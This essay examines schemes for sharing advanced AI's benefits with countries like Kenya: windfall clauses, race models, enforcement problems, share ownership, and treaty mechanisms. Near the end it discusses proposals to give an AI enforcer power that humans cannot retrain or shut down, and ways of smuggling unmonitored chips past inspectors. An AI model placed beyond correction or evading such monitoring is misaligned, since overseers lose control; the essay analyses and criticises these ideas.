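A holder of advanced AI could give away things it can't take back, such as a model's weights or large amounts of capital. But the recipient might then use them to resist the holder, and a holder that values relative power would count this as a serious loss. Zvi expects that most small groups in control of superintelligent AI would share some wealth but want to keep control.

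Trammell and Patel offer one reason to think ordinary people could keep some power anyway. AI may make it easier for small groups to cause great destruction, for example with engineered viruses, and governments might have to listen to people who could do that. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that such weapons mostly endanger humans and would matter less to a state run by machines. A government that did fear them would have a reason to keep its population small and closely guarded. The threat of such attacks would also be a form of pressure, so it doesn't support the hope that holders would share power freely.

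American help in rebuilding Western Europe and Japan after the Second World War is a partly encouraging example. The countries it helped became independent economic competitors. But the United States also wanted them as allies against the Soviet Union, so they had something to offer in return.

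## The windfall clause: how an early promise by AI firms would work

A windfall clause is a contract that an AI company would sign while its profits were still ordinary, requiring it to give away a set share of them if they ever became enormous. The contract would replace founders' pledges to give money away and companies' published principles, both of which can be abandoned.

The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its "common good principle", reproduced in the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, holds that people should develop superintelligence only if it benefits all of humanity and serves moral ideals that most people accept. Bostrom later defended a similar idea with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of their paper, anyone forced to take a risk should get a share of the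 reward. Kenyans, for example, would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everybody else, so on this view they have a claim on the profits too.

Bostrom also suggested how a company could honour the principle and still make its investors rich. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everyone on Earth would share the rest equally. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues turned this suggestion into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

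### Why a firm has to sign early

Signing costs a firm little while a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under their illustrative clause, it would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, those payments would be worth about $65 billion in 2019. Given the 1 per cent chance of owing them, the firm's expected cost is about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million that year.

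The cost of signing rises steeply as the windfall gets closer. By the same method, a firm with an even chance of earning those profits in five years would give up about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. Its directors would find that very hard to justify to shareholders.

A firm that signs might win goodwill from customers, recruit more easily, and face less risk that a foreign government will seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. An AI company could hardly count on savings of that size, but it competes hard for researchers. These benefits exist because companies need employees, customers and governments today, which gives those groups leverage. The clause would let them use it to secure a payment that arrives after their leverage is gone.

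O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the firms with the best prospects have the least reason to sign. In 2020 they could still describe a windfall as unlikely for any particular firm. Several developers now say they expect to build AI that can do most human work, so signing may already have a much higher expected cost than it did in 2020.

### The trigger and the rates

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a firm's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets. The table applies their illustrative rates to a firm that earns $3 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size.

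| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that band given away | The band in dollars | Payment on $3 trillion of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion | $0 |

The firm would pay about $371 billion, or 12 per cent of its profit. That is more than twice what the main donor countries gave in aid in 2025.

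The trigger is a share of world output because AI might make the whole economy grow so much that a trillion dollars would no longer count as a windfall. The small payments in the second band would give everyone practice and make it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. Each higher rate applies only to profit within its band, so the firm is always better off earning another dollar. The clause could also cover subsidiaries, to stop the firm from shifting profits to one that hadn't signed.

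In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second band, while Apple's profit was about 0.06 per cent of world output. Technology companies have since reached it too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned almost $160 billion before tax in 2025, when 0.1 per cent of world output was about $117 billion. If it had signed, it would have owed 1 per cent of the profit above that level, or roughly $400 million, even though most of its profit came from advertising. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each bringing in less than $117 billion a year, so neither would have owed anything even if it had no costs.

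Large payments begin only when a firm's annual profit reaches 1 per cent of world output, more than seven times Alphabet's 2025 profit. The total owed therefore depends heavily on how many firms succeed. One firm earning 9 per cent of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion, while ten firms earning 0.9 per cent each would owe only $96 billion between them, although their combined profit would be the same. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a world in which one or a few firms dominate, and it would do little for Kenya in a world with a dozen very rich ones. Drafters could lower the thresholds, but firms would then be less willing to sign.

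### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. The first is a fund whose expert managers would look for the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. The managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. The second is a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. The third is a set of specialist teams that would use AI to advance the UN's development goals, for example in health or infrastructure.

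The choice matters a great deal to Kenya. If the trust divided the whole $371 billion equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $45, and Kenya's roughly 57 million people would get about $2.6 billion in total. The expert fund might spend more than that in Kenya, since donors can often save lives more cheaply in poorer countries, but Kenyans would have no right to any particular sum. Under any of the three plans, Kenya's government might receive nothing directly.

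A case from colonial Africa illustrates the danger of leaving recipients undefined. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company was making. The Congolese could not object because no contract entitled them to the money.

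All three plans would distribute AI's benefits without giving recipients control over the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately leave aside who should control advanced AI, and the company shares they consider as a form of payment would carry no votes. A country that wants a say in how developers use their models would have to get it some other way.

### Why American law probably allows it

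Company directors must act in the company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues think the directors would win in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its judges seldom second-guess a business decision made in good faith. They do require gifts to be reasonable, and as a guide they use the federal tax rule that lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income.

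In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the one Delaware case on this point, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum amounted to 7 per cent of a company's net income or more than twice that. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was correct.

The firm in the table would give 12 per cent, and a more profitable one would give much more. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and by 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. Shareholders would also have only about three years after the signing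 to bring a challenge, because later payments would not restart that period.

In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases in which shareholders had challenged it. None of those cases involved a promise on this scale, though, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that judges may be more willing to depart from precedent over such a novel contract. Their argument also gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, because the promise's expected cost rises. The legal position has improved since they wrote, because OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

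Less is known about other countries. Chinese company law includes an aspiration that firms "bear social responsibilities", but courts do not enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese company law. The project behind *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which was meant to test the clause in seven common law jurisdictions, was shelved in 2023. Even where a firm can lawfully make the promise, it might be powerful enough to avoid keeping it by the time payment is due.

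### How a pledge could slow a dangerous race

A windfall clause might also make AI safer, because firms have less reason to cut corners when the winner of a race keeps less of the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race.

In the model, each firm has a capability, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without any precautions. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how bad a firm thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At e =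 0.8, a firm thinks losing to a rival is 80 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms with e = 0.8, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.3. The rival would then get almost s − 0.3, compared with 0.2s if it let the leader win. These two amounts are equal at s = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the rival would cut its own safety and win, so the leader can go no higher than 0.375. The chance of disaster is then 62.5 per cent.

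Now suppose both firms pledge to donate half of the prize. Bova and colleagues call the pledged share τ, so τ = 0.5. They also measure how far firms dislike the donations. Call this w, where 0 means that a donated dollar is as good as a dollar of profit and 1 means that it is as bad as a disaster. With w = 0.2, the pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τw) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

Enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, because each side now gets some of what it wants even if it loses. The leader can therefore be more careful, and its safety rises to 0.3/0.444 = 0.675. The leader values the prize at only 0.9, since it has to give half away, but is much more likely to receive it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.9 × 0.675, or about 0.61, and the loser's rises from 0.075 to 0.34.

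The table shows other pledges for the same two firms.

| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 12% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 68% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The winner does best with a pledge of about 68 per cent, the smallest that removes the risk of disaster entirely. Bova and colleagues find the same pattern whenever firms don't dislike the donations too much. But the firm with $3 trillion of profit would give only 12 per cent, which barely improves safety here. Rates low enough for firms to sign up may be far too low to make a race much safer.

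All of this is theory, and the numbers in the example are invented. The model assumes that:

- one firm wins, and each firm chooses its safety level only once;
- more safety always means less speed;
- firms are rational and, in this version, know each other's capabilities;
- a disaster destroys the whole prize and hurts every firm equally;
- no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster;
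- every competitor signs, and the winner pays.

The last assumption is especially demanding because American and Chinese developers would all have to join. If only some joined, investors might prefer those that didn't, which could offer higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying recipients partly in shares to reduce this problem, but they accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating bad incentives.

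### Signing early and signing late

Bova and colleagues also find that firms are often more willing to sign late, once everyone knows who is ahead, than early, before they know. In one typical race between two firms, with e = 0.5, both would agree early to pledge the whole prize if w was no higher than 0.4. At any w up to at least 0.5, firms signing late would accept some clause that guarantees full safety. In very dangerous races, early signing can have a slight advantage.

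Bova and colleagues see this as encouraging for early clauses. After learning its position, a firm that signed early would seldom prefer no clause, though a leader would often like to negotiate a smaller pledge.

The result can be reconciled with the leverage argument, which holds that delay makes agreement harder, because "late" here means late in the race, when the leader still fears a disaster and can lower the risk by promising to share. The model has no later stage in which the winner, by then safe and rich, decides whether to hand over the money. A leader that is far enough ahead also has no reason to sign. In the example, a leader with a gap of 0.8 could choose full safety and still win, so a pledge would cost it money without any benefit.

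### Executives who choose the causes

Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers dislike the donations equally. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that this assumption may be badly wrong if the winning firm's managers decide where the money goes.

Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 per cent of her company can spend 10 per cent of its profits as she likes. With a clause that gives away half the profits, she keeps 5 per cent and may also direct the 50 per cent given away. She couldn't spend that money on herself, but she could fund political causes she cares about. Winning the AI race would then be worth more to her. Her rivals would have more to fear from losing, because someone whose politics they hate would have trillions of dollars to spend.

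An adapted version of the race model shows how much this matters. Suppose the winner picks causes it values as much as its own profits, and the loser dislikes those donations as much as it dislikes the winner's profits. Safety then stays at 0.375, however large the pledge. If the loser dislikes the donations more than the profits (0.9 instead of 0.8), pledging half the prize lowers safety to about 0.35.

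One reply is that all three plans by O'Keefe and colleagues send the money to a separate body. Larks answers that he knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust for this purpose, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over the design of any such trust. He also expects little from company boards. They might stop a chief executive from spending the money on herself, but many technology founders hold extra votes or have filled their boards with friends.

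Larks's own remedy, which is more promising, is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance. If every firm had promised an equal cash payment to every person on Earth, firms would have little reason to care whose profits paid for it. So the objection, though strong against a vague promise to benefit humanity, is weak against a clause with a fixed list of recipients. However, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest persuading firms to sign by letting them influence the spending, which could undo much of the clause's safety benefit.

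### Owning shares instead

No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. In his 2019 talk, O'Keefe reported only informal pitches to a few places, which he said had gone fairly well. OpenAI probably came closest with its cap on investors' returns, which it has since dropped.

Recent proposals have focused more on ownership. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, in exchange for grants it had already promised. That October, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI severely disrupted the economy. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

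Shares start to pay much sooner than a windfall clause. If a firm earned $100 billion, a fund with a 10 per cent stake would have a claim on $10 billion of it, ignoring tax, while a clause with the illustrative rates would bring in nothing. The stake would be worth more than the clause until the firm's annual profit passed about $2.3 trillion. Shares can also carry votes, which would give the public some control.

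But somebody has to pay for the shares. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion costs $100 billion, whereas signing a windfall clause costs nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues, who discuss a similar fund in their report, note that directors can block unwelcome buyers, often once a buyer holds 10 to 15 per cent of the shares, and that Alphabet's share structure prevents outsiders from buying real control. A government could avoid these problems by demanding shares in return for subsidies, as Washington did with Intel, or by taking them by law, though in the United States it would probably have to compensate the owners.

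For Kenya, the most important difference is who owns the fund. OpenAI's proposal is for American citizens, and a national fund like those Anthropic listed would also belong to one country. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar drawback in taxes, because governments spend the revenue mostly on their own citizens, while a clause could pay people everywhere. They are unsure whether a clause would be better than a tax overall, and think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. An American fund could make a worldwide clause harder to obtain. If the US government owned a tenth of the firm with $3 trillion in profit, it would bear about $37 billion of the $371 billion that the firm gave away each year.

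## Whether an early promise would still bind after power has shifted

Premise 4 of the leverage argument is that early promises to share AI's benefits would still hold after power has shifted. The shift that makes such a promise valuable would also let the stronger side break it. A windfall clause signed today would fall due when the firm had become one of the richest organisations in history, and a treaty on sharing AI's benefits would fall due when one state had pulled far ahead.

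The chip supplier in the earlier example gets 35 of 100 units today, but would get only 3.5 in a new negotiation after AI had replaced most of its product. Suppose the supplier foresees this and secures a permanent promise of 35 units. Once AI arrives, the developer would give up 31.5 units by keeping that promise rather than renegotiating. If the supplier stopped cooperating, the developer would get 95 units alone, compared with 65 if it kept its promise.

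An early promise is worth having only if it gives the weaker side more than it could get by bargaining later. The stronger side can then gain the difference by breaking the promise, and the weaker side won't have enough leverage to prevent that. The weaker side therefore needs a court, a third power or a machine to enforce the promise, unless it has already received what it was promised.

### The commitment problem

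James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight when war is expensive and some peaceful division would nearly always leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

Suppose two states have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes all 200, and each side loses 20 units by fighting. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 units from war. By next year its chance will have fallen to 10 per cent. It would then expect to lose more by fighting than it would gain, so its rival could safely leave it nothing. Without a war, it can count on at most all 100 units this year and none next year. This is less than the 120 it expects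 from war, so it prefers to fight now.

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 70 units this year and 60 next year. The declining state would get 130 in total instead of 120, and its rival would get 70 instead of the 40 it could expect from war. The deal fails only because the rival would keep everything next year.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. In the example, if the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, its rival would have to leave it at least 30 units next year to avoid a war. The declining state could also get up to 100 units this year, for a total of 130, so it would have no reason to fight. A slow shift in power is therefore less likely to cause a war, although the declining state may still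 lose a little ground every year.

Justen sees this danger for China, which might attack American data centres before the United States becomes too strong to bargain with. Kenya can't threaten a war, so it can either use its leverage to get something now or exchange it for a promise that may not be binding later.

### Temporary power and lasting institutions

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply similar reasoning to the extension of voting rights in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can calm the poor by giving them money. But the poor know that the elite will have no reason to continue once the crisis passes.

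Suppose a revolution would be worth 30 units a year to the poor, and the elite can give them at most 100 in any year. If the threat of revolution arises one year in ten, payments made only under threat average at most 10 units a year, which isn't enough to prevent a revolution. The elite therefore has to offer the vote, which lets the poor set taxes even in years without a threat. If the threat arose every other year, the payments could average 50, and the elite could keep power by paying.

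So people who often regain power can rely on promises, because they will soon be able to enforce them again. Those who have power only briefly should use it to demand a change in who makes the decisions. If the leverage argument is right, countries without advanced AI belong to the second group, because their leverage may never return.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt explains much of the history, but the logic doesn't depend on who feared whom. A bigger limitation is that the vote isn't self-enforcing either, because soldiers and officials have to accept the result. A government with an army of machines would have fewer people to persuade before ignoring an election.

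Kenya can't get a vote in American elections, but it could get shares in AI companies, voting rights in a joint institution, or computers and models on its own soil. These are worth more than promises of the same size because the stronger side has to do more to take them away. It can end an annual payment just by not paying. But it needs a new law or a compliant court to cancel shares, and it has to send someone to Nairobi or hack into the computers there to remove a model.

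Immediate transfers cost the giver more today than a windfall clause does, so a country that insists on them should expect to be offered a much smaller nominal amount.

### What happened to three earlier promises

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns resembled a windfall clause. When OpenAI (2019) set up a profit-making arm, it capped what investors and employees could earn and assigned everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps with later investors. It said it was "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but also that it might update the structure as the world changed.

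OpenAI changed its profit cap several times. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was already in single digits, apparently for new investors. In 2023 the press reported that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate a cap doubles about every four years, and a 100-fold cap rises to about 3,800-fold after 20 years.

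In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps. Its *Our structure* explains that everyone now holds the same kind of ordinary stock. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The table illustrates what the non-profit exchanged. It assumes the old caps totaled $1 trillion, a made-up figure, and ignores the extra shares.

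| Total paid to all owners | Non-profit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse off if OpenAI earns the kind of fortune a windfall clause is meant to cover.

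The non-profit that owned the right to the excess agreed to exchange it after nearly a year of discussions between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so OpenAI did not simply break a contract. Public pressure also had some effect, since in May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion, but a jury found that he had filed too late, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The verdict is therefore little evidence of whether the conversion was lawful.

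The case does show how easily a promise can change when the only party able to enforce it is closely tied to the party that made it. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board, though one of the seven was due to leave it within a year. The cap existed to benefit the rest of humanity, who had no contract and no part in the negotiation. Microsoft, which had both, kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). That includes any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

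OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, makes a good point in the exchange's favour when he says in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the non-profit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand. A large stake now may well be worth more than a claim on a fortune that might never exist, or that the company might later find a way to keep. But the Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, so the public has seen little of the money so far.

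Anthropic made a safety promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had made this promise in its own policy, which it could amend without anyone else's consent. Its change to the policy is good evidence that such promises are weak under competition. Anthropic said its difficulty was that rivals were close behind, so we can infer little from the change about what a dominant firm would do. The change also doesn't show how a firm would treat a contract with an outside party that could sue.

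The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 is closer to the case of a weak country dealing with a strong one. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. It agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

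The memorandum contained no military guarantee. It required the signatories to consult one another if a dispute arose, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had given up what might have become its best deterrent against invasion in return for promises from the state most likely to invade. A country that closed its AI programme in exchange for later benefits would take a similar risk.

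Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help with dismantling weapons. Russia couldn't take these back when it later invaded, though they were worth far less than secure borders.

The case doesn't prove that Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Ukraine's leverage was weaker than the number of warheads suggests, because Russia controlled the launch codes, maintaining the weapons would have been expensive, and keeping them could have lost Ukraine the Western support it badly needed. Russia also waited 20 years before seizing territory, so the promise, or the circumstances around it, may have been worth something for a while.

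### Why a court might not enforce a windfall clause

A windfall clause would be a contract, so it would protect its beneficiaries better than Anthropic's policy or the Budapest Memorandum does. But in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, argues that English courts would still give a firm too little reason to honor the clause.

English courts award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, so a firm that refuses to pay risks paying roughly what it already owed, plus legal fees. The firm with $3 trillion of profit would owe $371 billion under the illustrative clause. If it had a 70 per cent chance of losing in court, refusing would cost it about $260 billion on average. The parties can't just add an enormous fine, because English courts won't enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to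 the injured party's legitimate interest.

A firm might gain even more by breaking the promise before the profits appear. Bridge imagines a majority shareholder who privately thinks one division has an 80 per cent chance of soon producing AI that would trigger the clause. The shareholder has the firm sell that division to a company that never signed the clause, in return for shares that go to the firm's own shareholders. The fund meant to receive the windfall could sue, but it would have to persuade a judge that an unproven product was about to earn more than 1 per cent of world output, and judges disregard losses they consider "remote speculation".

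A court can also order a firm to do what it promised. But it won't if the firm would then have to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, or if the fund gave nothing in return for the promise. It may also refuse because the clause promises money, for which damages normally seem adequate. A general duty to act in good faith might not help in these cases. Bridge's companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, notes that the Court of Appeal had ruled on an express duty of this kind only once in the previous decade, and had read it very narrowly.

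To make the promise easier to enforce, Bridge suggests that the fund should give the firm something in return and that the contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, though the firm would want sceptics about AI on the panel. He concludes that a well-advised firm could still escape its obligation. His argument covers only English law, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a duty of good faith that American law implies in contracts. His argument is also much weaker once the profits exist, because no judge would then call them speculative.

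The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a broader objection in 2020, which the post *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* reproduces. A firm that earned $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year. If drafting the clause had cost $10 million, the firm could outspend the drafters a million to one. Leike looked for legal cases that lopsided and found nothing close. In a British libel case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars against two defendants who spent about £30,000, and it won on most points.

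A commenter on the post replies that extra money soon stops helping in court, because there is a limit to how well even the best lawyers can argue. That seems right for an ordinary trial. But a firm with trillions of dollars could also spend money on changing the law, and the government that would have to enforce the clause might prefer to keep the money in the country.

### Shares and deposits

No international court can force a strong state to pay. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists other ways to make a state's promises believable, including a record of keeping its word, outside inspection, ratified treaties and small, reversible steps. China, for instance, could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States cheated.

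Justen warns that these tools may stop working as a state approaches a decisive strategic advantage. New weapons, enormous wealth or a defence against nuclear missiles could let it break almost any agreement with few consequences. Other states might refuse to make a deal once they believed this would happen, even if they were wrong.

Owning shares now avoids part of the problem, because the holder doesn't have to wait for the company to hand them over. If Kenya held ordinary shares, the company couldn't cut Kenya's dividend without also cutting those of its other investors, who would resist. According to Bridge, a promise of shares would also be easier to enforce than a promise of money, because English courts will often order a firm to deliver shares that the claimant can't buy elsewhere. A listed company's ordinary shares can be bought on the market, so it would have to create a special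 class of shares for Kenya. But a special class would separate Kenya's interests from those of other investors and make it easier to treat Kenya worse.

A holder of shares in an AI company has to trust its managers and the courts and lawmakers of the company's home country. Managers can withhold dividends or move the valuable business elsewhere, and a government can take over an AI company in an emergency. Kenya would probably have to receive its shares as part of a deal rather than buy them, since even 1 per cent of OpenAI would have cost about $8.5 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The US government has more to offer than Kenya, and Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that the government was discussing a stake with OpenAI in June 2026.

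With escrow, the stronger side deposits something valuable with a neutral third party and loses it if it breaks the agreement. Kenya would have to trust the holder of the deposit and whoever decided whether a breach had occurred. But a deposit deters a breach only if the stronger side would lose more than it gained. If a firm owed $371 billion every year, escaping that obligation would be worth about $3.7 trillion to it at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and no company could deposit that much in advance. Forethought argues more generally that escrow can't secure promises of future income, because an account can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet.

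Escrow suits smaller promises with an end date. A developer that promised Kenyan hospitals three years of access could deposit the cost of a replacement service with a bank in a third country.

### Growing in step

The United States and China could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither becomes strong enough to ignore the other. Suppose cooperation is worth 50 units a year to each, and cheating would bring 80 units in the first year but only 20 a year from then on, because the other side would retaliate. A patient government would not cheat. But if cheating led to a decisive strategic advantage, it might bring 100 units every year, with no retaliation to fear.

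Forethought's paper on early agreements sets three conditions for a promise to hold after power shifts. Each side must be able to see the other's strength, no single act of cheating must be decisive, and both sides must care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped with the second condition by limiting defences against nuclear missiles, which left both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

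Under this arrangement, each government has to trust its own inspectors and spies, but doesn't have to believe the other's promises. Trusting inspectors and spies is harder with AI than with missile silos, because a dangerous advance could happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

Specialised chips might help enforce an early promise. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding a security processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do. If the two powers didn't trust each other's engineers, each chip could carry one processor from each side and lock itself whenever the processors disagreed. A third country could also trust the chip, as long as it trusted the two powers not to collude. Kenya might reasonably worry that they would, since both could gain by keeping everyone else out.

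Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors take apart one finished chip in every thousand. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if someone slipped in only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and one may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Cameras and guards in the factories would have to prevent anyone from slipping in even one. A state could also secretly make chips without the security processor, so inspectors would need to watch chip factories everywhere.

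### Machines that enforce the agreement

Forethought imagines that the two powers could instead build an impartial military together, run by AI systems and strong enough to stop either from breaking the agreement. In the past, any such force would have been worth capturing, because whoever commanded it could have ruled both sides. Forethought hopes that AI commanders designed by both powers could be easy to inspect and hard to corrupt.

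Both governments would then have to trust an untested AI with more force than either of them had. If it had a hidden flaw, nobody would be strong enough to correct it. Even if it worked perfectly, it would enforce only the terms its builders had agreed on. A third country would be protected if those terms mentioned it and the builders could not later agree to remove them.

Forethought also suggests a gentler approach, in which the powers merge some of their functions until they can't easily separate, as European countries merged their trade policies and many of their currencies. Each must trust that the other will find separation too expensive. Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a country may leave anyway, and advanced AI could make it easier to replace what a former partner supplied.

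In a Forethought post, Davidson proposes building the promise into the leading state's own AI. Middle powers would demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In return, they would trade with the United States and leave its data centres alone, and it could still become as rich as it liked. Davidson thinks the United States might accept, since conquering its allies isn't an important American goal.

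Davidson also gives the strongest objection, which is that an AI system's refusal does not bind the United States if it can retrain the system, switch it off or build another one. To make the promise binding, the United States would have to give the AI so much political and military power that Americans could never take it back. Other countries would then have to check whether all of America's people and its other AI systems, working together, could defeat this one. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

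This remedy also conflicts directly with the survival-first view. People who fear losing control of AI want humans to be able to correct or shut down a dangerous system, but the remedy works only if humans can't. A weaker version that avoids the conflict is for American military systems to refuse unlawful attacks by default and for allies to be able to inspect the written rules that govern the systems' behaviour. The United States could still override this default, but retraining the systems would take time and might alert other countries or Americans who objected.

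### A switch in allied hands

Davidson's last resort is to give allies the ability to disable American data centres. The allies would keep supplying chips in exchange for access to frontier AI, and could destroy the data centres if the United States withdrew that access. One variant would put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in orbit. This addresses Justen's worry because the allies could still hurt the United States after it no longer needed their chips.

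The switch would free the allies from having to trust American promises, but they would have to trust that it still worked and that no secret data centre was beyond its reach. The United States would have to trust every ally with a switch not to use it for blackmail or let hackers take control of it. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this while it has any alternative, and Davidson himself expects the idea to become realistic only at a late stage, when the allies may have much less to offer.

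The threat may also be too large for most disputes. If Washington delayed a new model by two months, Britain would hardly destroy data centres that its own hospitals and companies relied on and risk a war with the United States. A switch that could slow the data centres, or shut them off a few at a time, would make a more believable threat.

Kenya wouldn't hold a switch under any of these plans. Even if Britain and Japan got their access terms extended to Kenya, Kenya would have to trust them to confront the United States on its behalf. It would do better to ask for a useful model that is safe to hand over, along with the computers to run it and staff training, all delivered before it signs.

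## Proposals to pair benefit-sharing with AI safety agreements

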